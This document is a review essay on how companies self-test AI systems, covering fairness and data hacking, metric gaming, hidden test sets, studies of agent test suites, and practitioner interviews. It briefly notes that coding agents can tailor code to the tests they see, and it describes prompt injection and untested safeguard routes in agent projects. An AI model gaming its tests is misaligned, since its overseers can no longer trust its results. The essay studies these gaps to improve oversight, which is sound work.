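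Searching across metrics gave even more freedom. Of 12 metrics, four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Such disagreement does not prove bad faith. Meding and Hagendorff describe the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, without accusing either side of deliberate fairness hacking. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. COMPAS could not satisfy both ideas of fairness at once because overall reoffending rates differed between the groups.

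A favourable result can also come from a lucky choice of data. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term for picking a model that looks non-discriminatory on one sample but not in general, whether the company does so deliberately or by accident. They trained four types of model to reduce differences between men and women, repeating this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On Boston mortgage data, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.08 percentage points between the sexes, about twice that of the other types. On its best division, the gap was 6.74 points and it looked like the fairest of the four. On German credit data, its gap fell from an average of 9.22 points to 0.80 on its best division, although the four types had similar averages on that data.

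### Passing a discrimination test and discriminating anyway

These experiments used models that sort people into categories. Generative models add further problems, because someone has to decide what fair text looks like. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) gives four examples in which a plausible test does not predict how the model behaves in use.

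In one experiment, researchers created 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, identical except for names and email addresses suggesting a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarised them. On ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a summary matches a reference text, every model scored almost equally across the groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average. But when another LLM acted as a hiring manager and used Llama-2-7B's summaries to choose whom to interview, it selected white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2%. A company that chose a model by its ROUGE scores could therefore have picked the more discriminatory one, even though its test showed almost no difference between groups.

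In a second experiment, Zollo and colleagues studied red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They had seven language models write attacks and tried them on four chatbots. Across all the attacks, Llama3-8B was the most easily provoked into offensive replies about women. On Mistral-7B's attacks alone, it seemed the least easily provoked of the four. Mistral-7B was a reasonable choice of attacker, so a company could reach the wrong conclusion by accident.

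The length of the conversation also mattered. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when each attack came as a single message, but better when the attack followed several ordinary questions about health or mathematics. Results for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 depended on a setting that users can change. At a low value, an automatic classifier gave pictures of women from four ethnic groups similar scores for sexual content. At higher values, the scores for Latina women rose sharply while the others barely changed.

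The first experiment used a simulated hiring manager, and all these models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence that such mismatches can happen than of how often they happen in current products.

The usual remedy for hacking is pre-registration, in which testers commit to their methods before seeing any results. Meding and Hagendorff, Black and colleagues, and Kaur all recommend some version of it. In the five-metric example, committing to one metric lowers the unsafe system's chance of passing from 67% back to 20%. But a company that had pre-registered ROUGE would still have picked Llama-2-7B. Zollo and colleagues found that a wider set of measures, including the tone and length of the summaries, would have given some warning.

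Whether pre-registration works also depends on who holds the record. Under the AI Act's internal control, the provider holds it and could write several plans, then show only the one that worked. Black and colleagues suggest requiring deployers to record all the analyses they ran before choosing a model and the data for auditing it. Such a log would also let an honest team change a bad criterion openly, which a strict rule against changes would prevent.

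### Narrow tests and familiar tests

Committing to a test plan early does not help if the plan is too narrow. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then tested them in a more rural area nearby. For logistic regression, the gap between men and women rose from 8.69 to 30.63 percentage points. The type of model that looked fairest in the city was not the fairest outside it. A lender that tested only in the city could therefore mislead a rural branch even if it reported its results accurately.

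deVadoss examines whether a penalty could stop companies from misdescribing how customers use a system. An authority would compare the declared mix of uses with real traffic and charge λ times the squared distance between them. For example, if the insurer declares only home questions when the real mix is half home and half motor, the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The misstatement raises its chance of a pass from 14% to 78%. If a pass is worth V, the gain is 0.64V, and this particular lie stops paying once λ exceeds about 1.3V.

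Small exaggerations can still benefit the company. For a slight misstatement, the gain is proportional to the size of the misstatement, but the penalty is proportional to its square. In deVadoss's model, therefore, no finite penalty makes perfect honesty the best strategy, except in special cases. A larger penalty does limit how much failure a company can hide, and quadrupling the penalty parameter λ halves the model's general upper bound on that amount. The paper's numerical evidence is all synthetic, and the scheme works only if someone outside the company can see what customers actually ask.

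A test also becomes less informative when a company uses it to tune its system. Each time the insurer rewrites its prompt to fix one of the 60 cases, the prompt fits those cases more closely, and the score becomes a worse guide to how the system will handle new customers. This can happen without anyone intending it. Coding agents can likewise tailor their code to the tests they can see.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study how a social media platform can deliberately improve its published safety score by showing people a reworded or recaptioned version of the same harmful post that the scoring software rates as milder. Suppose the platform's average harm score must stay at or below 0.20. If harmful posts can score as low as 0.10, a feed made up entirely of them could pass. Burnat and Davidson's fix is to give every version of a post the highest score that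 any version receives. If that score is at least 0.85 for every harmful post, harmful posts can make up no more than 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of what users see. The insurer could similarly fail a whole group of rewordings if any one of them gets a bad reply. However, the fix covers only the kinds of rewording that the auditor has listed.

The standard way to guard against tuning is to hold some cases back for the final test. This works well if the cases are new and the team doesn't keep returning to them. But if the same team writes both the tuning cases and the held-back cases, both sets will probably miss the same problems. Black and colleagues propose that regulators keep hidden test sets for high-stakes uses, but acknowledge that developers can gradually overfit even to a test they never see. They suggest replacing the cases regularly or using several sets.

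Hidden tests can also measure the wrong thing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten and widened it on three. On a clinical reasoning benchmark, the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where companies had invested heavily, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose but users were no better off. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that private and public versions reward different skills, and it disappeared when both rewarded the same ones. It is a reason to check what held-out cases measure, but it doesn't justify publishing them all.

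deVadoss's "sealed audit" goes further than a held-out set. Before the system handles any conversations, an auditor randomly chooses which of them to check and locks the list cryptographically, so that nobody can read it early or alter it later. The auditor grades those conversations afterwards and then reveals the list. Neither the company nor the model can give them special treatment, and because they come from real use, they include messages that no test author imagined. The disadvantage is that customers have already received any bad answers by then. An outsider also needs access to private conversations, and the protection disappears if the deployer controls the grading.

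### When a false declaration pays

A company that knows its system falls short may still gain by declaring it acceptable, for example by saving on repairs or launching sooner. The threat of a penalty deters it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If an insurer would gain £200,000 from an early launch and lose £2 million if caught, the chance of detection has to be above 10% to deter it.

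*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar example with fines from Indian data protection law. It assumes that compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and that a company caught breaking the rules loses 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputation. Compliance is then worthwhile if the chance that a breach both happens and is detected is above 2.9%. These inputs are illustrative, but it is sensible to conclude that where fines are already large, regulators' ability to detect breaches matters more than raising the fines. Self-declaration is vulnerable because the authority often has no reason to look for breaches. Investigators have probed this weakness with covert tests of Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency label.

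Raising every penalty may drive good companies out of the market along with bad ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives regulators two goals, keeping non-compliant providers out and keeping compliant ones in, when providers know more about their systems than regulators do. It also derives a condition for the rule itself: if two ways of behaving both break the rule, switching randomly between them must break it too. A rule that compares only average approval rates would fail this condition, because a lender could favour men on half its days and women on the other half and still show equal averages.

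Liability could make up for weak inspection, since people harmed by a system can sue without waiting for a regulator. But they have to know that the system harmed them, and a rejected job applicant often won't. It may also be unclear whom to sue. Zollo and colleagues note that US civil rights law has traditionally focused on deployers as the decision-makers, while recent cases suggest that developers may be responsible too. Fines and lawsuits also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that wrongly believes its system passed sees no risk to weigh. If penalties depend on what the company knew, they may discourage it from looking for problems.

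The best reason to trust a deployer's own test is that failures often hurt the deployer, but some failures benefit it. If an insurer's chatbot promises flood cover that a customer doesn't have, the insurer gets a complaint and perhaps a court case, so it has good reason to test for this. But if the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they are not covered, some will never make a claim. The insurer then saves money and may not hear about the mistake, so it has less reason to test for it.

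Acting on that interest also requires watching the system after launch. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that commercial pressure leads companies to design evaluations to confirm they are ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It cites figures that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Small firms may lack staff rather than concern about failures, but many of them would still be slow to notice that a test had misled them.

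## What public code shows about developers' test suites

Many software projects publish their code and tests on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, so researchers can count what developers check and what they leave out. Two teams have done this for agents, which are LLM applications that can write text and also take actions, such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email.

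### Unit tests and evals

Suppose the insurer's chatbot can use a tool that takes a policy number and returns the customer's cover and excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays). A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and compares the result with a fixed answer. A unit test for this tool might look up a made-up policy and check that the excess is £250. Another might check that a wrong number produces an error and not somebody else's policy. Such tests run in a fraction of a second, give the same result every time and don't need a language model.

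These tests would also pass if the chatbot told the customer that the excess was £25, or never used the tool and invented a figure. A prompt regression test could catch either error, because it checks whether a prompt still produces acceptable replies after a change to the prompt or the model. For example, it might send "pipe burst kitchen gone am i covered" to the chatbot 20 times, with the made-up policy on file. Each reply would have to say that the policy covers burst pipes, give the excess as £250 and avoid promising a payment. The wording will vary, so the test needs an LLM judge or a rule that accepts different phrasings.

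In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary smart-home agent that turns on the lights when a user says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, the agent sometimes offers to turn on a lamp instead, but a unit test of the light switch would still pass. They recommend keeping a set of important prompts with acceptable answers and running it against every new version of the model.

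They also separate testing, which checks that software behaves as intended, from evaluation, which measures qualities such as accuracy, bias and safety. A custom eval is a form of evaluation, but developers can write one in the same files as their unit tests, so the two are easy to confuse in code. Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for developers, covers tests with a fixed expected outcome and tests in which an LLM judge gets separate instructions for each case. The instructions describe what a good reply does and which mistakes to look for, including ones real users have seen. Google recommends these judge-based tests for products in real use, although they take a lot of work to maintain.

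### How the first study chose its tests

Hasan and colleagues (revised April 2026) studied 39 frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) and 439 applications built with such frameworks. A deployer's product is usually closer to an application than to a framework. They searched GitHub for frameworks in June 2025 and kept popular ones written in Python. They then searched for projects that used these frameworks and excluded copies, one-person projects, and projects that were short-lived or rarely updated.

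At the last step, the study discarded applications with fewer than two test files, which removed 705 of the 1,144 remaining projects (62%). Some of these may have had tests under other names, because the search recognised only files whose names begin with "test_". Even so, the study shows what developers test when they write tests, so it probably makes agent projects in general look better tested than they are.

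The frameworks contained 15,964 tests and the applications 110,891, too many to read, so the team drew random samples of 377 and 382. Samples of that size give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Each project contributed in proportion to its number of tests. Ten applications held about 70% of the application tests, so they supplied most of that sample, and many small projects can't have contributed any. The percentages describe the pool of tests and may be quite different from those in a typical project.

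The researchers then identified the main thing each test checked. They found 35 kinds of subject and grouped them into 13 components, mostly taken from an older model of multi-agent software. Two of them independently labelled 15% of the tests, and one then labelled the rest. When they first named the subjects, the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa rose to 0.87 after a third researcher settled the disputes.

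### Many tests for tools, few for prompts

| | Frameworks (377 tests) | Applications (382 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main subject of the test** | | |
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 29.7% | 39% |
| The model that plans and decides | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |
| **Method the test uses** | | |
| DeepEval, which relies on an LLM judge | 0% | 1.1% |
| Fixing the model's randomness setting | 0.5% | 0.8% |

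Hasan and colleagues write that predictable components such as tools and workflows take over 70% of testing effort. That is roughly the combined share of the four most-tested components, which is 65% in frameworks and 75.6% in applications. The four are tools, workflows, logs and other outputs, and limits such as timeouts, guardrails and access controls. Tools and workflows alone account for only about half of the tests.

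The team regards the neglect of prompts as a dangerous blind spot, because a provider's update can break a prompt without anyone noticing. However, counting tests may understate how much work goes into prompts. A test that runs 200 customer messages from a file would count once, as does one in the study that only checks a memory object's name. The team got similar results by counting lines of code, but messages in a separate data file wouldn't add any lines. Each test also gets only one label, for its main subject. One test in the study prompts an agent to use a tool twice at the same time and checks that its reply doesn't contain the word "error", which exercises the prompt, the model and the tool together.

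The figure of about 1% also comes from only four or five tests in each sample, so the true share could be two or three times as high, which would still be very low. Most of these suites probably would not detect a prompt that had stopped working, but the study did not count how many projects have at least one prompt test.

The low figure for the model itself is easier to defend. In older kinds of machine learning software, tests of the model take up 24–30% of the effort, but those developers often train their own models. Agent developers usually rent one that the provider has already tested. Hasan and colleagues suggest that agent developers may also prefer to test parts whose behaviour they can control and observe. But the insurer wrote its own prompt, so neither the model provider nor the maker of the framework can test that prompt on the insurer's behalf.

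Search steps also received few tests, although IMDA recommends testing them separately.

Tests of tools are still worthwhile. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,268 posts and code samples about faulty agents into 11 types of bug. Most could occur in any software, such as wrong settings or a function that receives the wrong kind of data. Only a few, such as bad prompts and replies that the program can't read, are specific to language models. But developers are probably more likely to ask for help with a crash than with a fluent wrong answer, so such collections may miss many of the failures that a custom eval is supposed to find.

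Developers may also be testing the same things twice, since the four most-tested components were the same in frameworks and applications. Hasan and colleagues suggest that framework makers state what they have already tested, so that application developers can spend their time on their own tools and workflows. This would work only if the statements were reliable, and framework makers would be writing them about their own products.

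### How developers handle replies that vary

Most of the tests used ordinary methods. A direct check, such as whether a value equals 250, appeared in 81.5% of framework tests and 72.9% of application tests. Developers often added looser checks, and about 16% of framework tests and 22% of application tests looked for a word or pattern somewhere in the output. Roughly a quarter of all tests checked that the software handled errors properly.

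DeepEval is a toolkit for testing output that varies. In one of the study's examples, an agent looks for résumés that suit a job at a particular company. An LLM judge checks that the output names that company and no other, and the test passes if the judge's score is at least 0.7. The developer chose both the criterion and the threshold, so this is a small custom eval inside a test file. Only about four of the 382 application tests used this method.

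Developers can also reduce variation in the model's outputs by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This makes faults in the surrounding code easier to find, but customers may use the application at a different setting.

More than a fifth of the tests avoided the problem by replacing part of the system with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. This is sensible for checking the surrounding code, but it can make a safety test look stronger than it is. One test in the study checks an agent that should block messages containing personal data. It replaces the detection service with a stand-in that always reports an email address and a phone number, then checks that the agent gives no reply. The test message contains an email address but no phone number. The test therefore shows that the agent blocks a message when the detector reports personal data, but it would pass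 even if the real detector never recognised a phone number.

Hasan and colleagues found only one statistically significant difference between the ten most popular frameworks and the rest. The popular ones more often checked whether the code had called a stand-in correctly.

### Security tests in 157 projects

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined whole projects instead of individual tests. They selected 157 agent projects that had at least 100 stars on GitHub (roughly, likes from other users) in May 2026. Each project had to use a model to take actions, such as editing files or controlling a browser. Coding tools and browser agents are over-represented, and the sample includes products from large AI companies, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

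The team read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded four things:

- where the agent can receive requests or act
- what safeguards limit its actions
- what tests the project contains
- how ordinary features could combine to create a risk.

Every label had to refer to something visible in the project, and the same item could receive several labels. For example, a plugin system counts as a place where the agent can act because it gives the agent new tools. It is also a safeguard if it checks permissions, and part of a risk if a malicious web page could make the agent misuse the plugins.

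The tests fell into four overlapping categories:

| Kind of test | Projects | Example of what a project checks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 (87.3%) | The software cleans up old workspaces correctly |
| Security or safety | 95 (60.5%) | A browser agent can't visit forbidden websites |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like | 78 (49.7%) | The agent chooses the expected tools for a task |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or adversarial | 8 (5.1%) | An agent's scheduled tools withstand injected instructions |

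Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. One project can appear in all four rows, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

The evaluation category is very broad. It includes benchmarks of how well an agent does online research as well as simulated attacks, so it doesn't show that half of the projects evaluate safety. The 5.1% is also uncertain, because Dai and colleagues describe both of the last two categories as including adversarial and red-team material. Another team might have drawn the line between them differently and counted more than eight projects.

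Some tests in the smallest category, however, are modest. One project checks that its software places fixed instructions before any text from files or users, and that it rejects file paths containing suspicious characters. Both are useful defences against prompt injection, but these unit tests cover only the code that assembles the prompt, so they would pass even if the model followed every malicious instruction it read.

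An agent that reads only text the company wrote has less need for prompt injection tests, because an attacker has few ways in. Among the projects that Dai and colleagues judged to need adversarial tests because of untrusted content, 97.8% had none. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the 5.1% figure for the whole sample.

### A safeguard on one route may be missing on another

Suppose the insurer's website asks customers to log in before the chatbot can look up their claims. The insurer later gives the same claims lookup tool to an assistant that answers emails, but forgets to add an identity check. Somebody could then obtain another customer's claim by sending an email, even though the website's login test still passes and anyone reviewing the code will find both a safeguard and a test for it.

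Dai and colleagues found that agents often have several routes to the same capability. Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command line, files, a browser, the web and external tools. In 123 projects (78.3%), they found that an action that normally needs approval might become available by another route, such as an automatic mode.

General controls were more common than protections for particular routes. Of the 152 projects with overlapping routes, 142 had some approval or authorisation step. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 30.4% had no sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a command can do. Of the 155 where passwords or access keys could leak, 36.1% had no specific means of managing or hiding them. In one project, hexstrike-ai, someone could reach the computer's command line through an API without logging in, and the team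 found no sandbox.

These figures show where a gap could exist, and Dai and colleagues stress that the risks they recorded are not confirmed vulnerabilities. The study doesn't count how many routes lack a safeguard, and a project may rely on protections outside its public code. Still, a checklist with the entry "access control: yes" would miss the insurer's email problem. Dai and colleagues recommend defining each safeguard by what it protects, such as customers' claims, and applying it to every route. They also recommend tests that fail when somebody removes the safeguard. The insurer could try this in an afternoon by switching off its identity check and seeing whether any test fails.

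### Comparing the two studies

The 1% for prompt tests and the 5.1% for adversarial tests aren't evidence that testing improved between 2025 and 2026, because Hasan and colleagues measured shares of tests and Dai and colleagues measured shares of projects. A project with 1,000 tests, including one for prompt injection, would count fully towards the 5.1%, although that test would make up only 0.1% of its suite. The two figures also cover different problems, since a prompt regression test mostly checks ordinary requests.

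Half of the projects contain material relevant to evals, but DeepEval appears in only about 1% of application tests. These figures can both be correct because developers often keep evals in separate scripts and data files, as Alibaba's DeepResearch project does, and a search for Python files beginning with "test_" can easily miss them. Teams can also write their own LLM judges without using DeepEval. The 1% figure is good evidence that such methods are rare within unit tests, but not that developers rarely evaluate their agents.

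The studies also differ on how many projects have any tests. In the later study, 87.3% of projects had conventional tests, while only 38% of the active applications in the earlier one passed the filter for test files. The later study included only projects with at least 100 stars and accepted tests in any form, which probably explains much of the difference. Less popular projects may well have fewer tests.

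Despite these differences, both teams found plenty of tests for ordinary code and far fewer for what happens when the model changes or receives hostile input. Their agreement makes the finding more credible because they used different samples and methods. Their main shared weakness is that they could study only public code. Dai and colleagues also used an LLM to help find relevant material. They checked this material by hand but did not measure how often two reviewers would label the same project alike.

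### The tests that companies keep private

A bank or hospital that deploys a chatbot may test it differently from the developers of an open-source coding agent. It may have compliance staff and money for outside testers, as some deployers in the Singapore pilot did. Or it may have bought a finished product and written no tests. Public code can't show which is more common.

Companies may also keep their eval sets private, to protect customers' data or to stop developers from tuning their systems to the test cases, so a project with no public evals could have hundreds of private ones. This matters especially for Codex and Gemini CLI, whose makers may test them on internal systems that aren't visible on GitHub.

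Research on private eval suites is hard to find. The closest substitute may be the dataset in *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), which pairs 2,087 prompt templates with 12,623 criteria for judging the output, or about six per template. Developers had shared the templates publicly through LangChain, a company that makes tools for LLM applications. In one template, the model must give no more than five highlights from a financial table in a professional tone, and the criteria cover the number of highlights and the tone.

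The developers wrote the prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the criteria. Its first drafts missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so Vir and colleagues had it look for omissions and then remove criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. When they reviewed the criteria for 200 prompts, they added fewer than 0.02 per prompt and removed fewer than 0.2. This is good evidence that a model can turn a developer's instructions into a checklist, but it doesn't show which checks companies run or what pass marks they use.

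The public prompts may also differ from those that companies keep private, since 29 were for analysing horse races and only 18 for customer support. Because the criteria come from the prompt, they are likely to share its omissions. If the insurer's prompt never mentions customers who write poor English, a checklist made from it probably won't either.

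## What practitioners say about how they test

Most companies keep their tests private, so researchers have asked the people who write them. Van der Maden and colleagues held 19 interviews between February and May 2025 with people at organisations ranging from fewer than five staff to more than 500. The interviewees included software engineers, designers, researchers, data scientists and two people in marketing. Their products included software that turns medical conversations into notes and tools for law enforcement.

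### People do most of the judging

Twelve of the 19 practitioners interviewed described "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product informally and forms an impression of it. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts such as lawyers, 13 ran automated tests, and only three actively used LLM judges. The true numbers could be higher, because people may forget to mention things in an open-ended interview.

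A vibe check can involve a lot of work. One participant, who made a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters and read the replies aloud. They recorded scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet, but the scores still depended on whether a line sounded right to them.

Manual evaluation was also common at Microsoft. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people from product teams, then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff. They received 332 responses, of which only 182 covered LLM features. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 76.6% reported spending manual effort on evaluation, and 36.3% agreed that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently.

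The 76.6% figure for manual testing is a share of people, not of working time, and 36.3% is the share of people who saw a lack of proper mechanisms. The other 63.7% didn't necessarily think that evaluation was in good shape, since some may have had no opinion. Van der Maden and colleagues misread both figures, citing them as showing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper mechanisms.

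About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried LLM judges, although 65.6% agreed that evaluations using LLMs are unreliable. Some teams even used a judge to check code syntax, which an ordinary program can do exactly.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people, and concentrates on the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in full or pilot use. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark set, which the study defines as a prepared collection of tasks with expected outputs. The insurer's 60 messages with notes on good replies would meet that definition, so these teams lacked even a set like that. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users.

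In the survey, 74% of respondents relied on human review and 52% on LLM judges. Only 31 people answered this question, so even with a random sample the 74% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. The 74% also includes people who check an agent's work during normal use, so a company whose engineers approve every action would count even if it had never tested the agent before launch.

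Some of the interviewed teams combined the two methods sensibly. The judge gave each reply a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring replies plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge was confident about.

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) also found mostly manual testing, but among third-year undergraduates. It analysed 99 individual reports from 21 team projects on a software course. The most common approach was exploratory testing, which meant trying out the product with set goals in mind. The second most common was ad hoc testing, which had no plan and usually left no record. The course had taught the students scripted and automated testing, and the reports counted towards their final evaluation, so they had reason to present their testing well. The study gives some evidence of how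 new developers test but very little of how companies do.

### Signs of more formal testing in 2026

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that teams increasingly define their evaluations early and use the results to guide development, instead of testing only at the end. The findings come from interviews with 20 people between February and May 2026 and a survey of another 80, all of whom built agents for software engineering.

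This doesn't show that the people interviewed in 2025 have changed their practices. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at big technology companies, and code is unusually easy to check because a computer can run it. Between 71% and 95% of survey respondents agreed with each of the five changes that the interviews had suggested. But the survey asked how far they agreed with statements drawn from the interviews, which may produce more agreement than an open question would.

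Lyu and colleagues also warn that a team can start treating its tests as the definition of correct behaviour simply because they exist. If the insurer's test cases never mention floods, its staff may still come to think a chatbot is finished once it passes every case.

Pan and colleagues mention a 2024 survey of 1,300 professionals by the toolmaker LangChain. Vendors benefit if developers say they need better tools, so vendor surveys deserve more caution than those by university researchers.

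### Choosing a number that people will accept

At Microsoft, 46.5% of respondents agreed that the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc, and 31.2% agreed that many teams use common metrics without considering whether they suit the product. Some choices of metric have more to do with communication than with measurement. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one person who worked on content moderation said they chose the F1 score as "the easiest way to have one number".

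The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful posts that the system flags. It equals 2PR/(P + R). Suppose one filter has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 score of 72%, but the first misses 40% of harmful posts and the second misses 10%. The participant knew that precision and recall could be reported separately but thought this would not help colleagues understand the result. That is a fair reason to put one number on a slide, but whoever approves the launch should see both precision and recall.

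At another company, the product managers, designers and engineers discovered that they meant different things by "quality". They settled on "groundedness", or faithfulness to the customer's documents, partly because people rejected it least. A metric chosen this way may be good, but it can leave out harms that nobody in the meeting raised.

### When a bad result doesn't say what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". Sometimes the result is too vague to act on, as when a young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team took the complaint seriously, but it was unclear whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole structure of the conversation.

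Even a precise result can have many possible causes. Suppose the insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a shed is covered. The search step may have fetched the wrong policy, the prompt may have pushed the model to sound reassuring, or the model may have misread the right passage. If the insurer gives the model the correct passage by hand and the answer is then right, the search step is probably at fault. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This is slow and can miss faults that appear only when several parts interact. One participant described a problem caused by a combination of six components.

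Teams can also fail to decide what to do about a bad score. The participant whose company measured groundedness asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer was that the team would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether the product could be withdrawn over a bad score. Another participant said that when problems were found late, colleagues launched anyway and promised to deal with them afterwards.

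A company can truthfully say that it tests its product even if no result would have stopped the launch. Customers and regulators who rely on that assurance would learn more by asking what score would have stopped the launch and who had the authority to stop it.

One participant's team used a more orderly method borrowed from safety engineering. They first listed outcomes that must not happen, turned them into requirements for the product, and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then showed which requirement the product had not met, though not always which component was at fault. Starting from harms also makes it harder to choose a metric just because it is familiar.

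### Safety questions that researchers asked or left out

These studies contain little about suicidal customers, leaks of personal data or worse service for people who write poor English. That could mean teams rarely test for these problems, or that researchers rarely asked about them.

| Study | Who took part | How the questions covered safety |
|---|---|---|
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 people building LLM products | Not among the five listed interview topics |
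| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviewees and 182 survey respondents at Microsoft | Direct questions on safety, bias and red teaming |
| Magalhaes and colleagues | 99 students | No separate category in the analysis of their reports |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams and 86 survey respondents with agents in use | Red teaming as a possible answer, and safety failures in a late interview topic |
| Lyu and colleagues | 20 interviewees and 80 survey respondents building coding agents | Not a separate interview area, but safety trade-offs emerged as a challenge |

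Pan and colleagues asked respondents which methods gave them confidence in the quality of their system's outputs, "whatever 'high quality' means in your context". Respondents could select red teaming, but the published results combine it with other methods, so readers can't tell how many selected it. The question about who suffers from safety failures came under the tenth of 11 interview topics, and interviewers reached that topic only if time allowed.

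The interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. Many relied on limiting what the agent could do, for instance by letting it read data but not change it. Read-only access can prevent a lot of damage, but it doesn't stop an agent from revealing what it reads. Of the surveyed systems with reported data sources, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

The Microsoft survey asked about safety directly and got more informative answers. In it, 55.9% reported safety evaluations, 48% red teaming aimed at harms such as offensive output, and 39.7% evaluations of bias and fairness. Every team also needed approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing an LLM feature, and again after a major change such as a new model. Specialist teams may do some of the testing for product teams, which could explain why the survey figures are far below 100%. The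 board is part of Microsoft, so this is still first-party assessment, but the team that built the feature doesn't have the final say. Few small deployers could set up a similar arrangement.

*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports 12 interviews with people whose work included measuring representational harms, such as stereotyped or demeaning descriptions of a social group. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), which appears to draw on the same interviews, found that practitioners wanted to use public measuring tools but often couldn't. It warns that companies may then write their own measures, which outsiders may not understand, or not measure at all. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues conducted five interviews with people who make public safety benchmarks.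 Interviewees said that it is hard to get different raters to agree on safety concepts and that it is unclear how to make results carry over to real products.

Pan and colleagues' questionnaire and the topics listed by van der Maden and colleagues leave out some of the most useful questions about self-testing, including whether a team lowered its pass mark after a failure, how often it reran a test before reporting a pass, and which harms it decided not to test. People might not answer these questions honestly, but researchers could still ask them in an anonymous survey.

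### Are informal checks good enough?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks and expert impressions are a necessary adaptation to LLMs, and that researchers should help teams improve these methods instead of trying to replace them. They point out that general benchmarks fit particular products poorly and that users can reasonably disagree about which answer is best. Familiar metrics may not match what users experience, and new testing frameworks take time to learn.

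One participant's story supports this. In a trial where users spoke their thoughts aloud, the product did something only loosely related to a user's request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted. A test with one expected output would have recorded a failure.

The argument that informal checks are necessary is convincing for qualities such as tone and humour. It is weaker for whether a chatbot quoted the right insurance excess or revealed somebody else's claim, because a team can write down the correct answers. The popularity of informal checks isn't strong evidence that they are necessary, since they take little time and money. Several participants were unhappy with their own methods, and one called them "not at all scientific".

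A more serious objection is that a vibe check often leaves nothing for an outsider to verify. Only six of the 19 participants described documenting and sharing their evaluation methods. If a designer at the insurer tries 30 messages and likes the replies, there may be no record of the messages, the failures or what the designer considered a good reply. Without that record, a regulator can't repeat the check, and neither can the insurer after the provider updates the model. A vibe check would also fall short of the AI Act's requirement to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

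But a subjective judgement can still be recorded. Somebody else could read the creative writing spreadsheet, for example, and disagree with the marks. The insurer's designer could likewise save each message and its reply, along with a sentence explaining the verdict. Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend simple records, mainly so that teams can learn from earlier projects. Such records would also help an auditor, provided the team keeps the bad results and shows them.

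### What self-reports cannot show

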